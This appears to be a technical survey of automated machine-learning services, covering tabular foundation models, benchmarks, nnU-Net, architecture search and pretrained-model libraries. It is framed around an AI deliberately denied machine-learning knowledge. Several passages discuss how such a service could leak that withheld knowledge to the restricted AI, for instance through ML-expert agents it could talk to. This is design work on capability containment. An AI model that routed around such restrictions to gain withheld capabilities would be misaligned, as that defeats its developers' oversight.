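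The user has almost nothing left to decide about machine learning, with no algorithm to pick and no training to monitor. By default, the largest Kumo model builds its own ensemble by averaging 16 predictions, each made with the columns scaled and ordered differently. For regression it gives 999 quantiles instead of one number, so the chemist can see how wide the range of plausible solubilities is. The chemist still has to choose the target, decide which columns a new case will have, and make sure the measured rows resemble the ones to predict, all of which depend on the chemistry and on how the predictions will be used.

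The weakness is that such a model always returns an answer. Cheng and colleagues warn that wrongly labelled rows, or rows from a different population, can worsen the predictions without any warning. They also worry about filtering out artificial tables with a weak signal, because many real datasets look like those tables. A lot of science depends on weak signals, so a service built on such a model should test its predictions on held-out rows each time and report the score next to the score for guessing the average.

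AutoML pipelines can now include foundation models, so a designer can have both in one service. The "extreme" preset in AutoGluon 1.6, for example, relies mainly on three foundation models, including TabICLv2, alongside boosted trees.

### Where the services stand

TabArena is the main public comparison. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. Most of the rest were duplicates, not really tables, or did not represent a real prediction task. TabArena splits each dataset into training and test rows at least nine times and ranks the entries by Elo, the chess rating system. The chance that a method rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ is 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. TabArena fixes the rating of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings at 1,000.

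BeyondArena followed in June 2026. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, chose 142 datasets out of 1,128, including some that range up to a million training rows, and fixed the rating of another default model, the boosted-tree package XGBoost, at 1,000. Ratings on the two boards are therefore not comparable with each other. Cheng and colleagues reproduce both boards as they stood in October 2026. "Tuned" below means that the software also tried many settings and combined the results:

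| Method | Kind | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, largest | Foundation model | 1,957 | 1,429 |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 1,289 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network | 1,476 | 1,225 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

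Kumo and LimiX-2, the top two on TabArena, are effectively tied. Qu and colleagues report that Kumo won 49% of its direct comparisons with LimiX-2, though it made its predictions about 36 times faster. Kumo has a clearer lead over tree-based models such as tuned LightGBM, which it should beat about 96% of the time by the Elo formula.

Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. TabArena also reports "improvability", the average share of a method's error that switching to the best method for each dataset would remove. It is about 4% for Kumo and 17% for tuned LightGBM. A designer who prefers an older, simpler service would therefore lose some accuracy, but probably not enough to rule it out in most scientific uses.

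AutoGluon lies between the two groups. In the September rankings by Jäger and colleagues, its "extreme" preset scored 1,737, and its "noncommercial" preset, which adds TabPFN-3, scored 1,786. TabPFN-3.5 scored 1,866 in about a fifth of the "extreme" preset's time. It needed about two seconds per 1,000 training rows, while tuning took about seven minutes for LightGBM and 49 minutes for RealMLP, although the machines differed.

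The people who run these benchmarks also build some of the leading models. Erickson, Purucker and others work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, and another maintainer, David Holzmüller, helped develop TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular. The code and most of the data are public, so outsiders can check the results, but a designer should still run the shortlisted services on a few datasets from the AI's own field.

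Licences may narrow the choice further. NVIDIA has released Kumo's weights under an open licence. Prior Labs allows free use of TabPFN-3.5 for research and evaluation but not for commercial work, and offers its most accurate variant, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, only as a paid service or company installation. According to AutoGluon, every model in its "extreme" preset is free for commercial use.

### Grouped, time-ordered and very large tables

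TabArena contains only tables whose rows are independent and identically distributed (IID), so a random split between training and test rows is fair. Much scientific data isn't IID. Hospital records are grouped by hospital, so a model meant for a new hospital should be tested on hospitals missing from its training data. A model meant to predict next year's measurements should be tested on measurements taken later than those it was trained on.

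The right split depends on the purpose as well as the data. Purucker and colleagues imagine two people with the same table of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds among transactions from the same period, and can split the rows at random. The other wants to stop new frauds as they happen, and has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would make the second person's model look better than it is. When Purucker and colleagues tried random splits on two grouped datasets, the ranking of the models changed drastically.

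In their June results, conventional methods did better on tables that were grouped, time-ordered, very large, or had more than 100 columns. Foundation models were clearly best on half of the 142 datasets and level with the best conventional method on another fifth. Many of the tables that were difficult for foundation models were difficult because of their size. For example, 57% of the time-ordered datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, against 8% of the others. When the analysis accounted for size, foundation models were still at a disadvantage only on grouped datasets and those with more than 100,000 rows.

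By October, foundation models had taken the top ten places on BeyondArena overall. They have also overtaken trees and conventional networks on wide scientific tables, at least those with few rows. Qu and colleagues report that Kumo came first on a benchmark of Raman spectra, where the typical table has 270 rows and 1,836 columns, and on a biomedical one with 546 rows and nearly 13,000 columns.

Large and grouped tables are still the weak points, and Kumo has its lowest ranks on both. The reason is fairly clear for large tables, since Kumo never trained on an artificial table longer than 60,000 rows, and each stage of its training mostly improved results on tables longer than those in the stage before. Jäger and colleagues found that tuned neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on grouped, time-ordered and large data. When tables of more than 100,000 rows were removed, TabPFN-3.5 matched the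 best conventional methods on grouped and time-ordered tables. However, on some of the grouped tables, the models in their tests were given the column that identifies the group, which the official BeyondArena procedure removes.

For a science-restricted AI, the best default is probably a foundation model for tables of up to 100,000 rows and a tuned ensemble of trees and networks for larger ones. On grouped data, the service should run both and compare them on groups left out of the training data. The AI can supply the grouping without knowing any machine learning. A chemist, for example, knows which compounds belong to the same family and whether the next ones will come from a new family. The service has to request this information because the table doesn't show how the AI will use the predictions.

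The number of folds, by contrast, can stay fixed in the software. For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, such as the chemist's, Purucker and colleagues got better test results by repeating five-fold cross-validation five times than by running eight-fold cross-validation once.

### What a fixed list gives up

A fixed pipeline can only choose models within its search space, and coding agents have started to find better models outside the usual search spaces. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), AutoGluon received a few extra models written by AI agents. It included them in its final ensemble on 43 of 45 datasets and gave them 54% of the weight on average. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), coding agents built whole pipelines around TabFM, a foundation model from Google. These pipelines took the top five places in a comparison on TabArena's datasets, ahead of AutoGluon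 and every foundation model tested.

A service of this kind would predict better, but it would put an AI with full knowledge of machine learning behind the interface, where the science-restricted AI could talk to it. The designer can get some of the benefit more safely by having agents write new models in advance, asking a person to check them, and adding the good ones to the fixed list. The pipelines from *TabFM-Auto* worked with other foundation models without a new search, raising their ratings by up to 143 points, so some of this work would still be useful when a better foundation model came out.

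## Choosing a service for images, sequences and graphs: self-configuring pipelines and architecture search

In a table, a column means the same thing in every row, so a model can learn what its values imply. Images, sequences and molecules are harder to model this way because their parts have no such fixed meaning. A pixel near the corner may show a cell in one photograph and empty background in the next, so a model that treated every pixel as a column would have to learn what a cell looks like separately for each position. A short stretch of DNA can have the same function in many places, and the atoms of a molecule have no natural order.

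Neural networks handle images, sequences and graphs by reusing the same weights across the whole input. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and a graph network updates its description of each atom from the atoms bonded to it. Somebody still has to decide how many layers to use, how large the filters should be and how long to train. A service can automate those decisions by adapting one proven design to each dataset or by searching through many designs. Adapting a proven design has the better record in medical imaging, where researchers have compared the two.

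### How nnU-Net sets itself up

Biologists and doctors often need segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan, with a category such as tumour, kidney or background. The usual network for this is the U-Net, from 2015. Its first half shrinks the image in steps, which helps it recognise large structures. Its second half enlarges the result back to full size, and direct connections between the halves preserve fine detail. Researchers have published many modified U-Nets. In *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019) argued that the plain version was hard to beat if set up properly, and they wrote software called nnU-Net ("no new net") to do the setup.

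nnU-Net first measures the dataset. It records the image sizes, the physical size of a voxel, the type of scan, the number of classes and training cases, and the range of brightness inside the labelled regions. Then it fills in three groups of settings:

| Settings | Examples | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | U-Net template, loss function, learning rate schedule, length of training, random changes to the training images | The developers' experience; the same for every dataset |
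| Rule-based | Voxel size, brightness scaling, patch size, network depth, batch size | Calculated from the measurements and the GPU's memory |
| Tested | 2D, 3D or two-stage 3D network; whether to delete stray fragments | Cross-validation on the user's data |

The rule-based settings depend on one another, so a person who changes one by hand usually has to revisit the rest. nnU-Net first rescales every scan to a common voxel size, usually the median of the dataset. It then plans the patch, the block of the scan that the network processes at one time, starting with a patch as big as the median scan. In most datasets that patch is too big for the GPU's memory, so the software trims it a little, recalculates the network's depth and estimates the memory again, repeating these steps until the plan fits. The depth depends on the patch size because the network keeps halving the image until another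 halving would leave fewer than four voxels along a side.

Hippocampus scans measure about 36 × 50 × 35 voxels, so one patch can hold the whole image. A liver scan measures about 432 × 512 × 512 voxels, and a patch of 128 × 128 × 128 would cover less than 2% of it. When a patch covers less than 12.5% of the median scan, nnU-Net also prepares a two-stage version, in which one network segments a lower-resolution copy of the scan and a second refines the result at full resolution.

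Finally, nnU-Net trains each version with five-fold cross-validation and keeps the best one, or the average of the best two. It judges them by the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two sets of voxels overlap:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A might be the set of voxels that the network labelled as tumour, and B the set that an expert labelled. If the network marks 100 voxels, the expert marks 80 and 72 voxels are in both sets, the Dice coefficient is 144/180, or 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

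An AI with no ML knowledge could use nnU-Net. It would supply scans with expert labels and get back labels for new scans and a Dice score. The expertise is in the rules, which Isensee and colleagues worked out on ten datasets. nnU-Net applies these rules once and tests only a handful of options, unlike the CASH searches that AutoML systems run on tabular data.

The fixed settings suit some tasks badly. Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net with the Dice coefficient in mind, but a scientist may care more about something else, such as finding every tiny lesion. In a competition to find the gaps between nerve cells in electron microscope images, nnU-Net came sixth of 39, and its developers thought that doing better might need a different loss function and image preparation specific to electron microscopy. The same limit affects other fields. *Automated Segmentation of Large Image Datasets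 using Artificial Intelligence for Microstructure Characterisation* (2024) applied nnU-Net to images of the fine structure of materials and also tried loss functions other than the default. A science-restricted AI could not change the loss function itself, so the service might offer a few alternatives under plain names, such as "favour small objects".

### Competition results and later tests

nnU-Net made its name in public competitions. When its developers described the first version in *nnU-Net* (2018), it led the online leaderboard of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, with the highest mean Dice score on every class but one across seven datasets. By the following year Isensee and colleagues had applied it to 49 tasks from 19 datasets and set a new best result on 29 of them, mostly against methods that specialists had built for the task in question.

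A 2019 competition on kidney tumours, which attracted more than 100 teams, helps explain this success. The top 15 entries all used some form of 3D U-Net, but entries throughout the ranking used the same type of network, so a team's choice of network was a poor predictor of its rank. nnU-Net later took first place on the open leaderboard with a plain 3D U-Net.

Since then, researchers have tried to replace the U-Net with transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and with Mamba, a newer design for long sequences. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) retrained the main contenders on six datasets under the same limit on GPU memory. None of the transformers matched the original nnU-Net overall. A Mamba network scored well, but its scores were practically the same after the team removed its Mamba layers. Some larger convolutional networks beat the original.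 The strongest, MedNeXt, came first on five of the six datasets, but took 68 to 233 GPU hours to train, compared with nine for the original.

nnU-Net's own developers ran that comparison, so independent tests matter. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Camyla*, collected 31 segmentation datasets that a single journal published during 2025, too recent for anyone to have tuned a method to them. They trained up to 14 designs on each. nnU-Net was best on 16 datasets and a Mamba network on 10. A smaller test on scans of a rare adrenal tumour, in *A Study of Anatomical Priors for Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Pheochromocytoma* (2025), gave nnU-Net a Dice score of 0.860 and two transformers 0.740 and 0.718. nnU-Net is therefore still a good default in 2026, although it is not always the best choice.

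The gaps between good designs are also small. Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, examined nine popular transformers and found that removing the transformer layers lowered Dice by less than three points in six of them. They then built a network that relies on its transformer layers. Across nine datasets it averaged 81.4%, against 80.7% for the default nnU-Net and 81.7% for MedNeXt. Tiny networks can come close too. On a set of colonoscopy images, *LightMIS* (2026) scored 0.15 points below nnU-Net with 99.61% fewer parameters. Wald and colleagues trained their network inside the nnU-Net software, so a person can add a new design to the service without changing what the AI sees.

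Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found a more serious weakness. They trained U-Nets with nnU-Net's recipe on images of colon polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions. For comparison, they adapted DINOv2, a general image network pretrained on 142 million images, to each task. On new polyp images from the same source as the training data, the two approaches had similar Dice scores, 0.880 and 0.878. The adapted network did better on all eight test sets from other collections, though on two of the skin sets its lead was small enough to be chance. On one set of polyp images it scored 0.698 against the U-Net's 0.632. However, it drew boundaries less precisely on images from the training source and found nothing in 10 of 380 images from one polyp collection.

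Cross-validation cannot reveal this weakness if the training images all come from one place. The AI can tell the service which laboratory or scanner produced each image and where the new ones will come from. The service can then hold out whole sources for testing, as it would hold out groups of rows in a table. If the new images will come from a different source, the service should include a pretrained network among its options.

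### Sequences and molecules

Biologists can use BioAutoMATED, which Valeri, Soenksen and colleagues published in 2023, to build models from DNA, RNA, protein and sugar-chain sequences. The user supplies a list of sequences, each with a measured value or a category. The software turns every sequence into a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each possible letter, so 50 letters of DNA become 200 numbers. It then runs three existing tools on the same data, using AutoKeras and DeepSwarm to search for neural networks and TPOT to search for conventional models.

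Valeri and colleagues used it to predict gene regulation, peptide-drug interactions and the properties of sugar chains. The software also shows which parts of a sequence most influence the prediction, and proposes new sequences that should score better. This output suits a science-restricted AI because it is in biological terms. An AI that knew genetics could recognise a binding site in it, or notice that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

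Protein data often needs a grouped split, as some tables do, because proteins that share an ancestor have similar sequences and often similar properties. The developers of *aMLProt*, an AutoML library for proteins, warn that random splits make results look too good. It is better to split by family, using the AI's knowledge of biology or a standard sequence-comparison tool, than to accept predictions only for proteins similar to those in the training data, which rules out many of the new proteins a biologist would want to ask about.

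Molecules can be treated as graphs, with atoms as points and bonds as links. Chemprop, a free package that chemists often use, trains a graph network with one general design, in which information passes between bonded atoms for several rounds. It can also tune a few settings, such as the number of rounds. With only 240 measured compounds, the chemist from the earlier example would probably do about as well by calculating properties such as weight and polarity for each molecule and using a service for tables. Graph networks become more attractive with thousands of compounds.

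### How architecture search works

These pipelines depend on somebody already having found a good design, whereas neural architecture search (NAS) is meant for cases where nobody has. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide NAS into a search space, a method for choosing candidates from it, and a method for estimating how good each candidate is.

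A space of complete networks would be enormous, so researchers usually search for a small building block, called a cell, and stack copies of it. Suppose a cell contains three steps. Each step applies one of four operations to the cell's input or to the result of an earlier step. The first step has 1 × 4 options, the second has 2 × 4 and the third has 3 × 4, which makes 4 × 8 × 12 = 384 designs. If each takes an hour to train, one GPU can try them all in 16 days. Li and Talwalkar searched a space of this kind with eight steps, for networks that predict the next word in a text. The same rule gives

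4⁸ × 8! = 65,536 × 40,320 ≈ 2.6 billion designs,

which would keep 1,000 GPUs busy for about 300 years. Commercial spaces can hold up to 10²⁰ designs.

The search method determines which few of these to try. Random search draws designs from the space. Evolutionary methods keep the best designs so far and make small changes to them. Reinforcement learning trains a second network to propose designs and rewards it when they do well. DARTS (2018) blends all the permitted operations at every step, adjusts their proportions by gradient descent, and then keeps the operations with the largest shares.

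Estimating the quality of candidates takes most of the computing power. The first NAS methods trained every candidate fully and used thousands of GPU days. Training each candidate briefly, or on a smaller version of the task, and then fully training only the most promising ones uses less computing power. Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* gives typical figures for its service. About 2,000 shortened runs take 6,000 GPU hours, and fully training the best ten takes another 1,920. Fully training all 2,000 would take 384,000.

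Weight sharing takes even less compute, about as much for the whole search as training a single network. The software trains one large network that contains every permitted operation at every step. To test a candidate, it switches on only the parts that the candidate uses and measures the validation score, with no further training. The scores are less reliable, though, because the shared weights have to serve every candidate and may not suit any of them well. Researchers therefore train the best-scoring candidate from scratch.

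### How much the search adds

Li and Talwalkar doubted that elaborate search methods were worth their complexity. Earlier papers had compared their methods with random search, but some had let it try only a handful of designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS had used and stopped weak candidates early. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, random search reached an error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading NAS method. On the next-word task, ENAS scored 56.3 and random search 56.4, where lower is better. DARTS still beat this version of random search. Random search combined with weight sharing set a new best NAS result on the next-word task and came close to DARTS on images.

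Random search is a good way to find a design that is good for its space, provided that the performance estimates are accurate enough to identify it. The chance that at least one of *n* random designs falls in the best 5% of the space is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 59 designs that is about 95%, whether the space contains a thousand designs or 10²⁰. Random search cannot help if even the best 5% of designs in the space are poor.

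Yang, Esperança and Carlucci reached a similar conclusion in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020). They tested eight NAS methods on five datasets and found that many struggled to beat the average design drawn at random from the same space. In the DARTS space, the training procedure affected the final network's accuracy more than its design did.

Some NAS researchers replied that these spaces were too easy. DARTS's space contains mostly good networks, so a clever search method can gain little over a random one. *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared guided search with random search on a series of larger and more difficult spaces for image tasks. Results varied with the problem, but guided search was substantially better on some large, realistic tasks. The objection is fair, and it also supports the main point, because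 search matters more when people have done less to narrow the space.

Medical imaging studies have directly compared architecture search with a well-configured standard design. Gao and colleagues found that DiNTS, a NAS method for 3D scans, averaged a Dice score of 58.0% on their 31 datasets, while AutoNNUNet, which uses Bayesian optimisation to tune nnU-Net's own decisions, averaged 64.3%. Choosing the best of the 14 ready-made designs for each dataset did about as well as AutoNNUNet, at 64.0%. In the 2024 tests by Isensee and colleagues, a network from DiNTS scored 65.3% on kidney tumours, where the original nnU-Net scored 86.0%. Part of that gap comes from running the DiNTS network in rival software, since another network also did worse in that software on most datasets.

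Gao and colleagues got their best average, 65.9%, from a system of AI agents that wrote new network designs instead of choosing from a list. The system made about 28 attempts per dataset and kept the best, so some of the gain may be luck. As with the agents that build models for tables, the gain comes from an AI with full ML knowledge inside the service.

Most of the expertise in NAS goes into choosing the search space, which a science-restricted AI without ML knowledge cannot do. If the service asked it to define a space, it would have to learn network design. If a person defines the space, the search may add little to what a good pipeline already offers. Very broad spaces are risky for a different reason, since an open-ended search can rediscover learning algorithms themselves. Where no proven design exists for a kind of data, specialists can run a search in advance and put the winning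 network into a fixed pipeline.

### What a commercial search service asks for

In July 2026 Google Cloud still documented its NAS service and did not list it among the products it had closed or planned to close. The service is aimed at companies that can spend several thousand dollars on an experiment. Google estimates that a typical custom search costs about $12,700, including designing the shortened training runs, and that coming close to reproducing one of its published results costs about $23,000.

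The customer supplies labelled data, a search space of possible designs, the code that trains each design, and a formula for scoring designs, which can combine accuracy with speed or memory use. Google provides ready-made search spaces and training code only for image and 3D vision tasks, so a customer with sequences or molecules has to write them. Google's software proposes designs, the customer's code trains and scores them, and the software uses the scores to propose better ones. The search returns the designs with their scores, and the customer then trains the best ten or so in full.

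Google recommends against using its architecture search service for small datasets or for data in which some classes are very rare, and both are common in science. It also advises customers to try conventional tuning first, and to have an in-house team that knows which parts of a network are worth changing. A science-restricted AI lacks that knowledge. If it ran the search itself, it would also see about 2,000 network designs with a score for each, which is close to the knowledge its developers meant to withhold.

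Commercial services can also be discontinued. Google closed its AutoML services for text and video in 2025 and directed customers to tune Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. That is probably an improvement for most customers, but for a science-restricted AI it would replace a narrow tool with a language model that contains machine learning knowledge. Open-source software such as nnU-Net avoids this problem because the designer can keep running the version that people have already checked.

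## Choosing from a curated library of pretrained models

nnU-Net and the search services train a new network for every dataset, so they need labelled data. With a curated library, the user instead picks a finished model and applies it, sometimes after a short round of further training. A biologist with ten unlabelled microscope images could not train a network on them, but might find a suitable one in the BioImage Model Zoo, a public collection of trained models for microscopy. *Bridging the gap* describes deepImageJ, an add-on to the image software ImageJ that runs these models in the program biologists already use. (Tabular foundation models are also pretrained, but they are general enough that the user hardly has to choose.)

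*ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a library designed for AI users. By July 2026 it had grown to more than 2,700 scientific tools, including trained models, databases and laboratory instruments. Each tool has a plain-language description and a list of its inputs and outputs. Contributors must supply test cases, and an expert reviews sample results before a tool enters the library. An AI can call a model without choosing hardware or settings, or dealing with the machine learning inside it.

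### Matching the problem to a model

Matching a task to a pretrained model takes more scientific knowledge than ML knowledge. The AI has to describe its data, such as fluorescence images of cell nuclei, and the output it wants, such as the outline of each nucleus. *PTMPicker* (2025) uses a form in which the user fills in the required attributes, including limits on licence and safety, and the software ranks models by how closely their descriptions match. A form suits a science-restricted AI because the designer can word the questions in scientific terms.

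How well a model can be matched to a task depends on its description, and descriptions in open collections are often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public host, and found technical limitations recorded for only 17% and training datasets for 39%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model descriptions there and found that about 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for, but few described limitations in any depth. An ML expert can use a model's design and training data to guess what the description leaves out, but a science-restricted AI cannot. The curator therefore has to record what each model was trained on and where it fails, and leave out models for which this is unknown.

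This keeps good libraries small. *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025* describes a pilot collection, BioAIrepo, that records what each model does, how its makers built it, and which data they used to train and test it. In September 2025 the collection held only a small set of models.

### Ranking the candidates

Several models may fit the same request. The simplest way to choose is to run them all on labelled examples and compare the results. *ModelLens* (2026) points out that this is infeasible with tens of thousands of candidates, but a curated library might offer five or ten. Labelling is the bigger obstacle, since an expert can take weeks to label 3D images.

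Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, rank segmentation models without any labels. They run each model on an image, add a little random noise to the image and run the model again. A model that suits the new images should give nearly the same answer twice, while an unsuitable one will be undecided about many pixels, and a little noise will tip them the other way. The score is

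score = 1 − (pixels that changed label) / (pixels marked in either run)

Suppose three models look for nuclei in an image of 10,000 pixels (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Marked in first run | Marked in second run | Marked in both | Marked in either | Changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 96 | 92 | 104 | 12 | 0.88 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 65 | 105 | 40 | 0.62 |
| C | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

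The score correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C first, even though C is useless because it labels the entire image as nucleus. Talks and colleagues saw this failure among their weakest models, and also found models that reliably outlined the wrong structure. A science-restricted AI could catch both errors by looking at the output, because it knows what a nucleus looks like.

The method worked well on the whole. Talks and colleagues measured how closely its ranking agreed with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.83 for 15 models that find mitochondria and 0.82 for seven that find nuclei. LogME, a well-known ranking score that, unlike this method, uses labels, scored 0.10 and −0.28. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) also uses labels, and rates a model by how well the categories it already predicts line up with the new ones.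 It scored 0.96 and 0.77.

Scores like LEEP and LogME come from transferability estimation, a field that tries to predict how well a model will perform after further training without doing the training. These scores work less well than the field's papers suggest. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tested six of them on the usual benchmark of image classifiers. LogME did best, with an average agreement of 0.57, but a fixed ranking based mainly on model size, which ignored the data, reached 0.91. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of the same networks, none of the scores was reliable across datasets.

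A library should therefore use automatic ranking only to shorten the list of candidate models. If the AI has even a few dozen labelled cases, the service should run every shortlisted model on them and compare the results, keeping some cases back for a final test.

### Checking that the new cases resemble the training data

A pretrained model can be excellent on one kind of case and useless on another that looks similar to a newcomer. One example is an interatomic potential, which takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each atom, so that a computer can simulate how they move. Physicists can compute the same quantities with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation, but it is so slow that simulations rarely cover more than a few hundred atoms for a few trillionths of a second. A universal potential is a neural network trained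 on millions of DFT results from across the periodic table, so in principle it works for any material.

Universal interatomic potentials were trained mostly on crystals. Fragapane and Deringer (2026), in *Amorphous materials as a frontier challenge for universal interatomic potentials*, tested them on five amorphous materials, whose atoms have no long-range order, and divided each model's error by the natural spread of the true values, so always guessing the average would score 100%. The best model stayed below 15% on all five materials. Several others exceeded 100% on energies, and one reached about 3,000% on amorphous silica. A model with a similar design but different training scored 2.3% on the same material. An AI that knew only that a potential covered silicon and oxygen would have no reason to expect such a large error on silica.

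The domain also depends on the property being predicted. Fragapane and Deringer found that one family of potentials produced amorphous carbon with roughly the right arrangement of neighbouring atoms but badly wrong stiffness, with some average values below zero, which is physically impossible. A library entry should therefore list the kinds of structure and the properties that somebody has checked, as well as the elements. The service can compare a request with that list automatically.

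No list covers every case, so the service should also warn about individual predictions that may be unreliable. The usual warning signal is disagreement within a committee, meaning several copies of a model trained separately. This signal is weaker than it sounds, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) used a committee of four to sort predictions for 3.76 million molecules into reliable and unreliable. The committee was right 57.6% of the time, while calling every prediction reliable would have been right 60% of the time.

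Mehdi and colleagues did better with a small classifier that uses a potential's internal description of each atom. It was right 71.6% of the time, and 93.2% on the quarter of molecules where it was most confident. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) compared potentials with different designs and found that their disagreement tracked the actual errors closely across many classes of material. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) pretrained the warning system itself on large datasets. The system gave usable warnings on several new datasets, and further training improved it on the hardest ones. All of these methods can run inside the service, which would need to report only the likely size of the error to the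 AI.

### Direct use or fine-tuning

The service needs DFT calculations on the new material to fine-tune a potential. A science-restricted AI could run these itself because they are physics and involve no ML.

In *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy*, Hänseroth, Flötotto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five universal potentials on seven compounds, with 2,000 DFT examples for each compound. Fine-tuning reduced typical force errors from between 0.15 and 0.45 electronvolts per ångström to between 0.02 and 0.07. The five models ended up about equally accurate, so the choice of model mattered less than having data from the right material.

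But it took some ML judgement, because Hänseroth and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate, the length of training and the weight given to forces until each potential could run a stable simulation. A fixed recipe now removes most of that work. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) applied the same recipe to six of those materials. Each run took 3 to 16 minutes on one GPU and cut the force error by a factor of 4 to 13. Training the same network from scratch on the same examples gave the same force error, so on these materials the accuracy came mostly from the recipe and the data rather than the pretraining.

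A fixed recipe can do hidden damage, though. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) fine-tuned the universal potential MACE-MP-0 on molybdenum disulfide, a layered material, with some sulfur atoms missing. They wanted to find how much energy a neighbouring sulfur atom needs to jump into a gap. Universal potentials predict this poorly because their training data contains few atoms in mid-jump. The fine-tuning data was 572 DFT calculations spaced evenly along the path of the jump.

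They compared three fine-tuning recipes. The plain one retrains all the weights, LoRA freezes them and trains small additional matrices, and replay mixes some of the original data into the new training data. They measured force errors on 200 held-out arrangements of atoms. They also gave each version a physics score, which combines 14 checks that any real material must pass and requires no DFT. For example, the forces must rotate with the material, and the three-body interaction energy must fall to zero as one of the three atoms moves away. They then ran each version on a crystal of pure sulfur, which was related to the fine-tuning data but not part of it.

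| Version | Force error (eV/Å) | Physics score (1 is perfect) | Simulation of the sulfur crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Above 0.151 | 0.91 | Ran normally |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.055 | 0.04 | Heated from 300 K to nearly 2,000 K, then failed |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | Ran normally |
| Replay | 0.151 | 0.99 | Ran normally |

All three fine-tuned versions predicted the energy of the jump far better than the original. Plain fine-tuning was the best recipe, or close to it, on both that measure and force error. But it had made the potential unusable outside the narrow new data, and only the physics checks gave a warning before the simulation failed.

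LoRA looks like the best compromise here, but this result covers only one potential and one material. In the ILMlip tests, LoRA left larger force errors than plain fine-tuning. The service should probably run two or three recipes, discard any model that fails the physics checks, and return the one with the lowest held-out error among the rest. The checks take about two minutes per chemical element on an ordinary workstation. They cannot replace a comparison with DFT, because a simple textbook formula for the forces between atoms scores 0.99 and still describes real materials badly.

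### Testing on held-out data

The usual held-out test is too easy when the held-out cases come from the same narrow set as the training data, as they did for molybdenum disulfide. The AI can ask for a harder test that uses a related material or condition it expects to meet later. Fine-tuned potentials sometimes pass such tests. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) found that fine-tuned silicon potentials stayed accurate on arrangements of atoms unlike any in the training data.

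The test should also measure what the scientist wants to know. In the ILMlip study, fine-tuning had mixed effects on predictions of how fast atoms and molecules spread through a material. For lithium in a lithium–silicon compound, it changed the potential's figure from 0.014 to 0.043, close to the DFT value of 0.041. In a potassium hydroxide solution, it cut the force error by almost three quarters, but water went from moving 8% too slowly to moving about 1.6 times too fast. A service that reported only force errors would have recommended fine-tuning in both cases. Whenever a reference value exists, the service should compare the original and fine-tuned versions on the quantity the AI asked about.

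Ellington and colleagues guarded against leaked test answers by barring pretrained models, but a library of pretrained models can't do that. Because BioAIrepo links to training data, the service can instead search that data for the AI's test cases and remove any matches. This check has to be automatic, because an AI without ML knowledge might never think to ask for it.

### When no model fits

Unlike an AutoML pipeline, which can attempt any table, or nnU-Net, which can attempt any labelled scan, a library is useful only for problems its curators anticipated. A laboratory with a new kind of sensor may find no model trained on similar signals. Fine-tuning helps only when some model is already close to what the task needs. The ILMlip potentials, for instance, cannot represent forces between distant atoms, so they are unsuitable for some charged surfaces, however much data the AI supplies.

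Matching software makes this failure easy to miss, because a list sorted by similarity always has something at the top. The service should therefore offer a model only if the request falls within the model's stated domain and the model beats a trivial predictor on the AI's own held-out cases. Otherwise, the service should report that it has no suitable model. The AI can then use a slower method such as DFT, or send its data to a fixed pipeline if it has enough labelled examples.

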